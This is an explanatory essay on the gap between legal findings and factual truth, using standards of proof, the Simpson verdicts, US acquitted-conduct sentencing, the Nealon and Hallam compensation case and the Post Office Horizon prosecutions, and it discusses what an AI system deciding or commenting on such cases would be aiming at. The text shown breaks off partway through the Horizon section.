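# Should AI legal decisions follow legal procedure or the underlying truth, and who decides when the two differ?

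## What a legal finding establishes and what it leaves open

Courts, arbitrators and officials settle disputes by declaring some facts established and attaching legal effects to them, such as a prison sentence, a debt or the refusal of a benefit. Such a declaration is called a legal finding. Factual truth is what happened, whether or not anyone can prove it. Legal findings usually match the factual truth, but a court may acquit someone who committed the crime or convict an innocent person after a lawful trial.

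The difference now matters to people who build and use artificial intelligence (AI), because tribunals (courts and other bodies that decide cases) have begun to use it for work close to the decision. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) describes systems that predict the outcome of lawsuits, handle online disputes and estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It also cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of "judicial operators" used generative tools such as ChatGPT. These tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer written prompts. A judge can ask an LLM to summarise a file, but can also ask whether the defendant did it. Someone then has to decide whether a good answer to that second question is the one that matches what happened or the one that the law requires on the evidence in court.

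### A theft that the prosecution cannot prove

In an invented case, Owen works evenings at a garden centre, and one night he takes £900 from the office safe. Nobody sees him, and the one colleague on shift with him also knows the combination. Two days later he pays £850 in cash into his bank account. He tells the police that he sold a motorbike to a stranger, and the prosecution never checks whether he owned one. The police also find a message on his phone in which he admits the theft to a friend, but they searched the phone unlawfully, so the judge keeps the message from the jury. The jurors think Owen is probably the thief, but they are at most about 80% sure, so they acquit.

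The fact-finder is whoever decides what the evidence proves. Here it is the jury. In other proceedings it is a judge, an arbitrator or an official, and it could be an AI system. The record is the evidence and argument properly before the fact-finder: the shift, the combination, the deposit and Owen's story about the motorbike. The message is not in the record, although the judge, the police and the prosecutor all know of it. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the fact-finder to make a finding, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial that side is the prosecution, so Owen does not have to prove that the motorbike existed.

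The acquittal frees Owen and bars the state from trying him again for the same theft, but it establishes very little about what happened that evening. Lewis Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that by acquitting, a criminal court declares only that the evidence is too weak to blame and punish this person for this accusation. In *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, Larry Laudan (2010) objects to how much this leaves unclear. Jurors who acquit may hold almost any view of the defendant's guilt, and the public cannot tell which, so an innocent defendant receives the same verdict as Owen.

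### How strong the proof must be

Criminal courts in the English-speaking world require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil disputes require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, also called the balance of probabilities, which lawyers commonly read as "more likely than not". Some serious civil decisions, such as committing a person to hospital against their will, require "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard.

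A comparison of harms can explain why the standards differ. Let *p* be the probability, on the record, that the defendant is guilty. Let C1 be the harm of a false conviction and C2 the harm of a false acquittal. A conviction does the first harm only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C1. An acquittal does the second harm only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected harm is *p* × C2. Conviction is the less harmful choice when

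(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, which rearranges to *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which fits the civil standard. If a false conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ten-to-one ratio matches the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Owen, at 0.8, falls between the two thresholds, so the garden centre could sue him for the £900 and win on the same evidence that was too weak to convict him.

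The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Probabilism* sets out this reasoning, which legal scholars have used since at least the 1960s. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines proposals to set a threshold in the same way for preventive sanctions, where the fact in question is a crime that a person may commit later. The simple version of the reasoning counts only the harm of mistakes, while a fuller one would also count the benefits of correct verdicts and adjust the threshold accordingly.

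A less welcome consequence is that the threshold should vary from crime to crime, because the harms vary. Ross imagines a serious crime, such as murder, with a high reoffending rate that long sentences could reduce. Acquitting the guilty then does more harm, so C2 rises and the threshold falls, possibly below the one for petty theft. Ross finds that perverse. He would let a harsher punishment raise the threshold through C1, but he would never let the danger of releasing a guilty person lower it through C2.

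Courts have declined to put a number on reasonable doubt. In *U.S. v. Glass* (1988), a federal appeals court held that jurors already understand the words "reasonable" and "doubt", and that definitions only "muddy the water". The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Lifchus* (1997) that the standard is lower than absolute certainty, but did not say how much lower. The blog Error Statistics gives 90% as the usual interpretation and adds that few legal systems are that precise. The American scholar Laurence Tribe defended this reticence in 1971 because he feared that jurors given formulas would come to see their task as mechanical and forget its humane side. Many philosophers also deny that a high probability is ever enough by itself. A programmer who wants software to turn a probability into a verdict has to write down the number that jurors can leave unstated.

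### Why findings and facts come apart

Legal systems create part of the gap on purpose. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the expected number of wrong verdicts as low as possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a criminal court that demands 0.91 accepts more mistakes overall in order to convict fewer innocent people. Suppose five defendants stand where Owen stands, each at 80%. Four of them are probably guilty, and the court acquits all five. (The threshold does not guarantee ten false acquittals for each false conviction, because the actual ratio depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that reach trial.)

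Exclusion rules widen the gap by keeping relevant evidence from the fact-finder, either to prevent error or to protect another interest. The American scholar James Bradley Thayer held that all evidence with logical force as proof should be admitted unless a clear ground of policy or law excludes it. Twining (2019), in *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*, reports that most specialists still accept this as the best account of the common law. Owen's message is strong evidence, but the judge excludes it because of how the police got it.

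Cases also have to end. Under the rule of finality, a decided case can be reopened only on limited grounds. In the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal, but a prosecutor cannot appeal an acquittal. Laudan points out in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* that a system concerned only with accuracy would allow both appeals, and he later calls this asymmetry probably the largest single source of avoidable error in the judicial system. If a clerk discovers next month that Owen never owned a motorbike, the discovery comes too late. The burden of obtaining evidence also limits what a court can establish. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham imagined a claim worth one day's labour whose only witness lives on the far side of the world. Either the claimant loses the right, or the witness bears a burden far out of proportion to the claim.

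The rest of the gap is ordinary human error. Peluso Lopes summarises research in which judges, like jurors and laypeople, show hindsight bias, confirmation bias and racial and gender stereotyping. In this research, the biases affect bail decisions, sentences and judgments of witnesses' credibility. People who favour AI in court rely heavily on these findings. Better reasoning could reduce these errors, but not the deliberate part of the gap. A flawless reasoner who saw only Owen's record might also reach about 80% confidence in his guilt, and would then have to acquit him even though he is a thief.

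### What justifies the procedure

The truth-first view justifies legal procedure mainly by how well it finds the facts. Bentham, who wrote on evidence mostly between 1802 and 1813, gave the view its classic form. In Twining's summary, the direct end of procedure is "rectitude of decision", the correct application of good law to true facts, and the indirect end is to avoid vexation, expense and delay where they outweigh the good they do. Bentham thought that no binding rule of evidence could serve the direct end, because any fixed rule lets in too much evidence or shuts out too much. He wanted judges to have guidance rather than commands. He had little patience with fairness as a reason for withholding evidence, and Lee (2025), in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, recounts that he compared it to fox hunters giving the fox a head start.

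Laudan applies this view to the modern criminal trial, which he calls "first and foremost an epistemic engine", a device for getting at the truth. Appeal courts speak of an error when a trial judge breaks or misapplies a rule, but Laudan speaks of one when a court convicts an innocent person or a guilty person escapes conviction, even if everyone followed the rules. By that definition, Owen's trial ended in error. Laudan proposes to work out first which rules a pure truth-seeker would adopt, much as Galileo worked out how bodies fall by ignoring air resistance. Only then would he ask what other values are worth and how much accuracy to give up for them. He does not conclude that rights and privileges should be abolished.

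Other philosophers have reached similar positions through different arguments. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman judges social institutions, including courts, by how much true belief they produce. According to *Why care about fair legal procedures* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, Ronald Dworkin values judicial procedures because they reduce the risk of legal error.

Someone who puts truth first can still support excluding some evidence. Lee contrasts Bentham and Laudan with the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who stresses the limits of the people and institutions that weigh evidence. Evidence that feeds a fact-finder's prejudices can make the verdict less accurate, so a rule excluding it may serve the truth. This argument supports excluding unreliable or inflammatory evidence, but not Owen's message, which is neither.

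On the procedure-first view, a fair procedure gives a finding authority and has value beyond making findings accurate. One argument for this view concerns dignity and participation. A court that hears Owen's account of the motorbike treats him as a person it owes an answer, and it would owe him that hearing even if everyone could foresee the verdict. Denise Meyerson is among the philosophers who hold that procedure has this independent value. Another argument concerns the right to punish. Sarah Summers argues that a belief that someone needs to be punished, even if true, is warranted only if the reasons for it come from a distinct type of process. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, considers justified belief in guilt a more plausible requirement for conviction than knowledge, but adds that a full account of legal proof also needs practical reasoning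 and political morality.

In laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, which Peluso Lopes reviews, participants went through different trial procedures and judged the results fairer when the disputants controlled the presentation of evidence and argument, regardless of the outcome. Later field studies of real hearings found that people who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept and obey the decision. Tom Tyler traced these judgements of fairness to four expectations: a chance to speak, trust in the authority's motives, respectful treatment as a full member of society, and neutrality. These findings concern perceived fairness, and a losing party may accept a verdict that gets the facts wrong. They still give a practical reason to care about procedure, because courts depend on losers complying.

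The two camps disagree about excluding Owen's message. A truth-first thinker sees the exclusion as a loss that some other good has to outweigh. A procedure-first thinker can say that a conviction obtained through an unlawful search would lack the authority of a court's judgment, even though Owen is guilty.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice requires an independent test of the right outcome and a procedure certain to reach it. For example, two people who want equal shares of a cake can let one cut and the other choose. In pure procedural justice, no independent test exists, so an outcome is fair if it comes from a fair procedure, as in a lottery. Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is the criminal trial, where the right outcome is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no procedure can guarantee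 it.

John Morss argues against Rawls that pure procedural justice better captures what people want from criminal law. A serious drawback of this position is that if the correct verdict is whatever a proper trial produces, then a jury that convicts an innocent person after a proper trial has made no mistake. Rawls's classification of criminal trials as imperfect procedural justice avoids this result. It is also compatible with the procedure-first view, since a procedure can be imperfect at finding facts and still have other merits. It also allows us to ask whether an AI system might be more accurate than the court, a question that makes no sense under pure procedural justice.

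### Who goes looking for the facts

The record depends on who assembles it. Under the party-led procedure of England and other common-law countries, the two sides choose and present the evidence. The court bases its findings on what they present and, as the High Sheriff of Oxfordshire's *Can Justice Be Fair?* explains, does not investigate for itself. Many Continental systems make the court responsible for seeking the truth. Germany's code of criminal procedure, for example, requires the court to take evidence, on its own initiative, on everything that matters for the decision. Such systems also tend towards what Lee calls free proof, under which judges may consider nearly all relevant and lawfully obtained evidence and weigh it without fixed rules.

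This difference could change the verdict in the case of Owen's motorbike. In a party-led trial, the prosecution's failure to check the vehicle register leaves a gap in the evidence, which helps Owen because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A court with a duty to investigate would be expected to send for the register. Its judges might then convict him on evidence that the English-style jury never had, without using the unlawfully obtained message. An AI system that searched for missing facts would therefore overstep the fact-finder's role in a party-led trial, but would do part of the judges' work in a court that investigates.

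### Three targets for an AI system

Asking an AI system to "decide Owen's case" could mean any of three tasks. Suppose juries in this court convict in six out of ten cases with similar evidence, and the phone message raises the probability of Owen's guilt from 80% to 97% for anyone allowed to use it.

| Target | What the system works from | Answer in Owen's case | What would make it a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
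| Predict what the tribunal would rule | Past rulings in similar cases | Conviction, with a probability of 60% | Juries convict more or less often than forecast |
| Apply the law to the record | Admitted evidence, burden and standard of proof | Acquit | The system misjudges the evidence or misapplies a rule |
| Estimate what happened | Everything known, including the message | Owen took the money, with a probability of 97% | Somebody else took it |

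A defence lawyer advising on a plea needs the forecast, the owner of the garden centre needs the estimate to decide whether Owen keeps the combination to the safe, and the court needs the law applied to the record. Using one answer in place of another causes problems. A forecast learned from past verdicts reproduces whatever prejudice shaped them, and a judge who adopts it as a ruling passes that prejudice on. A court that replaces its verdict with an estimate of what happened lets back in the message that the judge excluded and drops the burden of proof.

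Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, warn of a closely related failure, in which a system decides on weak evidence without correctly applying the burden of proof and so bypasses an essential part of procedural justice. They also doubt that LLMs estimate everyday facts well. Further training on legal texts does not help a model determine whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time, because case law does not contain the facts of a new dispute. General progress in AI may weaken that doubt.

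An AI adviser, unlike a judge, can defer, which means declining to decide until someone supplies specific missing facts. In Owen's case, the missing fact is the entry in the vehicle register. Linna and Linna point out that a judge may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear") and must deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap. When the evidence has a gap, the judge applies the burden of proof, which in Owen's case means acquitting him.

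## Acquitted, then held responsible: O. J. Simpson and acquitted conduct in the United States

On 3 October 1995, a Los Angeles jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, a retired American football star, of murdering his former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ron Goldman. The victims' families sued him, and on 4 February 1997 a civil jury found him responsible for both deaths. The damages came to $33.5 million, most of which he still owed when he died in 2024.

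The verdicts do not contradict each other, for the same reason that the garden centre could sue Owen and win after his acquittal: the civil standard of proof is lower than the criminal one. If both juries had put the probability that Simpson was the killer at 80%, they would have had to return exactly these verdicts. (Nobody knows what the real jurors thought.)

The juries also heard different evidence. The killer left bloody prints from an expensive and uncommon Italian shoe. Simpson denied ever owning a pair, and photographs of him wearing them emerged only after the criminal trial. He did not testify at that trial, and the jury could not hold his silence against him because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects defendants from having to give evidence against themselves. After the acquittal, he could not be prosecuted for the murders again, so he could no longer refuse to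 answer on that ground. The families' lawyers called him to the stand in the civil trial and questioned him under oath.

The two cases also had different parties. The rule against double jeopardy protected Simpson from a second prosecution, but the families had taken no part in the first case and had no control over how the prosecutors ran it, so the acquittal did not bind them. If Simpson had been convicted, the families could have relied on the conviction in their lawsuit, since the prosecution would already have proved the killings to a higher standard than the lawsuit required.

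Simpson either killed two people or he did not, so one of the trials ended in what Laudan calls an error. Each jury may still have applied the law properly to the evidence it heard.

### A thousand defendants

Take an invented court that tries 1,000 people, of whom 800 are guilty. It convicts 600 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 600 | 10 | 610 |
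| Acquitted | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 610 convicted people, 10 (1.6%) are innocent, and of the 390 acquitted people, 200 (51%) are guilty. Someone who knew nothing else about a defendant should put the chance of guilt at 80% before the trial, 98% after a conviction and 51% after an acquittal. An acquittal is evidence of innocence, but in this court an acquitted defendant is still slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent.

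Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio can be used to assess a court's mistakes as well as to guide the threshold for conviction. This court frees 200 guilty people and convicts 10 innocent ones, a ratio of twenty to one, so it is twice as cautious as Blackstone asked. But the ratio doesn't measure the total number of mistakes. A court that freed 500 guilty people and convicted 50 innocent ones would match Blackstone's ratio exactly but make 550 mistakes, compared with 210 for this court.

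Laudan objected that the ratio leaves out what happens after a false acquittal. Some of the guilty people who are acquitted will commit more crimes, and their victims are as innocent as anyone imprisoned by mistake. Suppose the court relaxes its standard and now convicts 680 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, which is 80 more guilty people and 20 more innocent ones than before. If each guilty person freed would commit one serious offence on average, the change spares 80 victims. Laudan thought that a citizen who compared the risks of becoming a victim and of being wrongly convicted might reasonably choose the looser standard.

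One reply is that the state itself imprisons the 20 innocent people, whereas other people commit the 80 offences. Many who accept that the state has a duty to prevent crime still think its duty not to punish the innocent is stricter. Another reply accepts Laudan's approach but corrects his arithmetic. When somebody really did commit the crime, convicting the wrong person usually ends the search for the right one. The 20 extra wrongful convictions may therefore leave 20 more offenders free, which cuts the gain from 80 offences prevented to 60. If the average is one new offence for every five offenders, the gain falls to 12, with 20 innocent people still in prison. Laudan is right that these crimes belong in the calculation, but the result depends on a reoffending rate that nobody can measure well, because nobody knows which acquitted people were guilty.

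### Longer sentences for acquitted conduct

Simpson's second verdict cost him money. In US federal courts, a judge can also use the lower standard of proof to lengthen a prison sentence. This happens when a jury convicts a defendant on one charge and acquits on another, but the judge decides at sentencing that the defendant probably did both. Lawyers call the conduct behind the second charge "acquitted conduct."

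The Supreme Court allowed the practice in *United States v. Watts* (1997). The New Republic's *When You’re Sentenced for a Crime That Even a Jury Agrees You Didn’t Commit* recounts that a jury convicted Watts of a cocaine offence but acquitted him of having a gun in connection with a drug crime. The judge increased his sentence because of the gun. An appeals court threw the sentence out as double jeopardy, and the Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion. It reasoned that sentencing judges had long considered facts beyond the conviction, and that an acquittal shows only a failure to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. A judge who finds the same facts by a preponderance of the evidence therefore does not contradict the jury. The sentence must still stay within the statutory maximum for the crime of conviction.

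Acquitted conduct can add years to a sentence. Dayonta McClinton took part in a pharmacy robbery in Indianapolis in 2015, after which somebody shot one of the robbers in the back of the head. The jury convicted McClinton of the robbery charges and acquitted him of the killing. The evidence that he was the gunman came from three other robbers, who had pleaded guilty and received shorter sentences in return for testifying. The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 57 to 71 months without the killing and 27 years to life with it. The judge sentenced him to 19 years, about 13 years above the top of the lower range.

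Keith Pharms and two others stole a car and fled from the police. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), a bullet from the fleeing car hit a police vehicle and narrowly missed the officer. The jury convicted Pharms on all five counts, including using a firearm during a crime of violence, but ticked "No" on the verdict form for whether the firearm was discharged. Jurors give no reasons, so we cannot tell whether they doubted that Pharms was the shooter or meant something else. The judge found it more likely than not that Pharms had fired, relying on a co-defendant, a cellmate and a social media picture of a similar gun. The judge sentenced him to 192 months, when the guidelines recommended at most 138, and said the sentence would have been different without that finding.

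### The 2024 amendment

McClinton asked the Supreme Court to end the practice, but the Court declined to hear the case in 2023. NCJA's *High court defers on acquitted conduct awaiting sentencing panel* reports that four justices thought the issue important but preferred to wait for the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. The Justice Department opposed a change, but the commission's seven members voted unanimously for one in April 2024, according to Bishop's *Sentencing Commission Limits Acquitted Conduct Sentencing* (2024).

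The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 826* took effect on 1 November 2024. It removes from the calculation of the guideline range any conduct "for which the defendant was criminally charged and acquitted in federal court". The wording leaves a good deal untouched:

- An acquittal in a state court does not count.
- Conduct that also helps to establish the crime of conviction stays in the calculation. The trial judge decides where the two overlap.
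- Judges may still use conduct that prosecutors never charged, or charged and then dropped.
- The guidelines are advisory, and a federal statute lets judges consider any information about a convicted person's "background, character, and conduct". The amendment expressly preserves that power.

A judge can therefore leave acquitted conduct out when calculating the guidelines range, then impose a sentence above that range because of the same conduct. Pharms's judge relied on the shooting to justify a sentence above the guidelines. The amendment also does not apply retroactively, so it did not shorten sentences like McClinton's.

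The commission expected few cases. Federal courts sentenced 62,529 people in the 2022 fiscal year, of whom 286 had gone to trial and been acquitted of at least one charge or convicted only of a lesser offence. That is less than 0.5%, mainly because almost everyone pleads guilty. The 286 were about 18% of the 1,613 people sentenced after a trial.

Disputes have continued since. In June 2026, *NC Doctor Says 'Acquitted' Conduct Skews Sentencing* (Daley, 2026) reported on a doctor convicted of false statements in connection with an $11 million Medicare fraud. She wanted the court to leave out conduct that she said the jury had acquitted her of, and the government replied that she had misdescribed the verdict. Software that calculated guideline ranges would run into the same problem, since it would need information on which court acquitted the defendant, on which count, and how far the facts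 of that count overlap with the rest.

On the constitutional question, judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the objections to the practice in 2026 but held that *Watts* bound them. Pharms asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to revisit the matter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices refused to hear a similar challenge from another defendant, Rami Ghanem. The refusal leaves *Watts* in force but does not endorse it. A bill before the Senate since December 2025 would bar judges from using acquitted conduct except to reduce a sentence. Michigan's highest court went further than the commission, holding in *People v. Beck* (2019) that the practice violates due process. Quinlan (2026), in *Mich. High Court To Weigh Retroactivity Of Sentencing Rule*, reports that the court has agreed to decide whether that ban applies to older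 sentences.

### Whether the practice is defensible

The Justice Department mainly argues that an act can be more likely than not to have happened without being proved beyond reasonable doubt, which is also how the Simpson verdicts can be reconciled, so the judge does not overrule the jury. The department adds that judges may already consider uncharged crimes, and that a person who was never charged is legally as innocent as one who was acquitted. It says the Michigan court never explained why only the acquitted person deserves protection. It also argues that fairness requires similar sentences for people who committed similar crimes in similar ways. A truth-first thinker will find much of this attractive, because if Pharms did shoot at the officer, ignoring the shot at sentencing treats him like a robber who never fired.

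Opponents of the practice include the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that supported the petition. Its *Pharms v. United States* (2026) argues that the practice takes away the jury's traditional discretion, weakens its check on government misconduct and deprives the courts of the legitimacy that comes from involving the community. Patricia Millett, a federal judge, argued that a defendant who faces several charges and insists on a trial gains nothing in practice from an acquittal unless the jury acquits on every count. The *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026), filed by Pharms's lawyers, notes that courts disagree about how much *Watts* decided. The ruling may have settled only a narrow point about double jeopardy and left open whether the practice violates the rights to due process and to a jury.

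The department is right that the findings are consistent, but that does not settle which standard of proof a judge should apply. The usual reason for a high standard in criminal cases is the harm of a mistake. If McClinton did not kill anyone, 13 extra years in prison for the killing harm him as much as they would have after a conviction for it. Simpson stood to lose only money in his second trial, so the comparison with civil liability is weak on the most important point, the harm of a mistake.

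However, the argument from harm applies more broadly than some opponents want. Extra years for an uncharged crime are just as harmful if the defendant did not commit it, so the argument is also a case against much of ordinary federal sentencing. To object only to the use of acquitted conduct, an opponent has to rely on the procedure-first claim that a jury's verdict has its own authority, which a judge should respect even when the judge is probably right about the facts.

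### What acquittals mean in Scotland and Strasbourg

Until the end of 2025, Scottish juries could return a verdict of guilty, not guilty or not proven. The last two were acquittals with the same legal effect, and the law never defined the difference between them. Many people took "not proven" to mean that the jury suspected the defendant but could not be sure. The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 abolished the not proven verdict from 1 January 2026 and raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of fifteen jurors to ten.

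A third verdict partly answers Laudan's complaint that an acquittal leaves the public guessing. Suppose the jurors in the invented court above return "not proven" for 250 of the 390 people they acquit, and 180 of those 250 are guilty. They return "not guilty" for the other 140, of whom 20 are guilty. The chance of guilt is then 72% after "not proven" and 14% after "not guilty", which is far more informative than a single figure of 51% for everyone acquitted. But the 70 innocent people given "not proven" now carry a verdict that neighbours and employers will read as an accusation, and they cannot appeal because they were acquitted. Scotland now has a single acquittal verdict, which is less informative but treats all acquitted people alike.

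The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with the related problem of what officials may say about a person whose conviction has been overturned. *Case of Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024) concerned two men whom English courts had convicted mainly on eyewitness identification. Victor Nealon served more than 17 years for attempted rape before tests found an unknown man's DNA on the victim's clothes. Sam Hallam served more than seven years for murder before new evidence undermined the witnesses. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions as unsafe but declined to declare Hallam innocent. The prosecution did not seek retrials.

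Both men applied for compensation. Since 2014, the law in England and Wales has allowed it only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not commit the offence. The government refused both claims but wrote to each man that he remained innocent of the charges. The men argued that the test forced them to prove their innocence and so violated the presumption of innocence in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

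The judges found no violation, by twelve votes to five. The majority held that states may decide who deserves compensation, provided that a refusal does not attribute criminal guilt to the applicant. A refusal under the English test means only that the new fact failed to prove innocence. Graham (2024), in *A Constitutional Clash Averted*, welcomes the ruling as a long-awaited clarification after years of British courts resisting Strasbourg's earlier judgments on the point. The dissenting judges called the test "virtually insurmountable", and *Statement on Sam Hallam & Victor Nealon*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, notes that more than 93% of applicants fail it.

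The test is hard to meet because it applies the criminal standard in reverse. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means about 91%, the state may punish people only if their probability of guilt is above 91%, and it compensates them only if the new fact brings that probability below 9%. The law treats everyone in between as innocent for the purpose of punishment but does not compensate them for the years they have already served. The majority correctly describes what a refusal logically implies, but this does little for Nealon, who has to explain to strangers why he received nothing for 17 years in prison when the law presumes him innocent.

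In the men's case before the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance, one of the judges, proposed a test for later courts that is useful far beyond compensation cases. Under this test, a civil court may find, and say plainly, that on the balance of probabilities a person did what a criminal court could not prove. It goes too far only if it suggests that the criminal case should have ended differently. Lord Mance saw no benefit in wording that hides the difference between the civil and criminal standards of proof.

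### When someone asks an AI assistant "did he do it?"

An assistant asked this question about Simpson can repeat the verdict, give its own estimate, or report each finding with its standard of proof and keep any estimate separate.

Repeating the verdict is safe but, in Simpson's case, misleading. Although "A jury found him not guilty" is true, a reader who does not know what an acquittal means will conclude that he did not do it, and will not learn about the civil case. The answer also does not address the question, which was about what happened.

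An estimate does address it, and could even be more accurate than the criminal verdict, because an assistant can draw on material that the first jury never saw, such as the photographs of the shoes. But public writing about a famous trial mixes tested evidence with rumour and partisan argument, and a reader who gets a confident "yes" can't tell which of these produced it. For less famous people, an assistant may have almost nothing to go on except the charge and the acquittal. In the invented court above, an assistant that reasoned from those alone would put the chance of guilt at 51% and could answer "probably" about all 390 acquitted people. It would be wrong about 190 of them, and it would give the same answer to every employer and landlord who asked.

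Defamation law also gives a practical reason for care. In England, a publisher who calls a living person a murderer must prove on the balance of probabilities that the accusation is true. A conviction is enough to prove it, but after an acquittal the publisher must rely on other evidence. In the United States, the person suing usually has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented about him, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it. That reasoning would be less help to a company if its assistant told an employer that an acquitted applicant was guilty and the employer believed it. Calling Simpson a murderer carries little risk of this kind, because he is dead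 and defamation law in both countries protects only the living.

Reporting the findings separately avoids most of these problems. An assistant could say that a criminal jury acquitted Simpson in 1995 because the prosecution had not proved murder beyond reasonable doubt, and that a civil jury held him responsible for both deaths in 1997 on the lower standard of more likely than not. If the user wants a view on what happened, the assistant can add that the published evidence points strongly to Simpson, name the main items, and make clear that this is its own assessment, not a court's finding. Lord Mance's test also applies here, since the assistant can say that Simpson probably did it without saying that the criminal jury should have convicted him.

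A question about Hallam needs a shorter answer. A court convicted him, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because new evidence had made it unsafe, and the law presumes him innocent. If an assistant added that he "failed to prove his innocence" when he sought compensation, that would be close to the literal truth but would leave most readers thinking he was guilty. If it mentions that he was refused compensation, it should explain the test for receiving it. It should not volunteer a probability of guilt, because no standing finding supports the accusation, and a guess could seriously harm a living man while telling the user very little. If the user presses for one, the assistant can describe the evidence and its weaknesses instead.

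Article 6 binds states, so a government department that used AI to draft its refusal letters could breach it, but a private company's chatbot could not. In an earlier British compensation case, the Strasbourg court called a mention of "innocence" in such a letter "both unfortunate and unnecessary" and advised officials to avoid the word in future decisions.

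## Convicted on faulty computer evidence: the Post Office Horizon cases

Courts also wrongly convict people, and in Britain they did so hundreds of times on evidence from one computer system. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors brought charges of theft, fraud or false accounting against more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices. The evidence was usually that a branch held less cash than it should have according to Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Many of the defendants had taken nothing. The Post Office was the supposed victim, yet it investigated most of the cases and brought them itself as a private prosecutor.

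### From a software fault to a guilty plea

The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how Horizon worked. Sub-postmasters ran local branches, often inside their own shops. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office rolled out in 2000, recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. A branch could not move into a new trading period until the sub-postmaster had completed a statement of its accounts for the previous one. The software offered no way to dispute its figure. Sub-postmasters could ring a helpline, but the Post Office still expected them to make up any shortfall from their own money or their future pay.

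Suppose a branch holds £10,000 and a fault makes Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice. Horizon then shows that the branch should hold £12,000. The sub-postmaster can pay in £2,000 that she does not owe, or she can declare that the branch holds £12,000 and hope the error corrects itself. If she makes the false declaration and auditors then count the cash, they will find £2,000 less than Horizon shows, and she will have signed a statement she knew was untrue. Nobody has stolen anything, but the prosecutor has some evidence of theft and a strong case of false accounting.

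Horizon had several kinds of fault. One sub-postmaster, Mr Latif, who trained others to use the system, moved £2,000 between two terminals and saw it disappear from the system. Seema Misra recalled that her trainer rang the helpline about an unexplained shortfall of about £200, and that the shortfall doubled when the trainer followed the instructions. Fujitsu's staff could also insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without telling the sub-postmaster, and these entries would look like the sub-postmaster's own.

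Josephine Hamilton rang the Horizon help desk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006. The Post Office charged her with one count of theft and 14 of false accounting over a shortfall of £36,644, although its own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. It agreed to drop the theft charge if she pleaded guilty to the rest, repaid the money and did not blame the computer. She pleaded guilty in November 2007 and received a community sentence.

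Courts normally treat a guilty plea as very strong evidence, because few people confess to crimes they did not commit. Hamilton's plea shows how weak that evidence can be. She could not show that the software was at fault, judges often imprison people who steal from an employer, and a guilty plea usually reduces the sentence. Many innocent people in her position would have pleaded guilty.

### Why courts trusted the computer

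Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 prevented a party from using a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the rule burdensome and accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, but Horizon's errors were often neither obvious nor caused by data entry.

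Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that from 2000, courts instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant could show that it might not have been, the party relying on the evidence had to prove that it had been.

A defendant needed evidence to trigger that shift, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. Fujitsu recorded every keystroke in every branch and kept logs of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see these records. The Court of Appeal knew of no prosecution among the 42 before it in which the Post Office had disclosed an error log. In Misra's case, Post Office staff resisted a request for Horizon data because their contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year.

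The presumption also invites a mistake about probability. Imagine 10,000 branches that each complete 12 statements a year, or 120,000 in all. Horizon produces a large false shortfall in one statement in 2,000, which makes 60 a year, and thefts produce another 60 large shortfalls. The software is right in 99.95% of statements, so the presumption that it works looks entirely reasonable. But half of the large shortfalls are false, and a jury that knew only about the shortfall should put the chance of theft at 50%. (Michigan's automated fraud findings against benefit claimants went wrong on a larger scale.)

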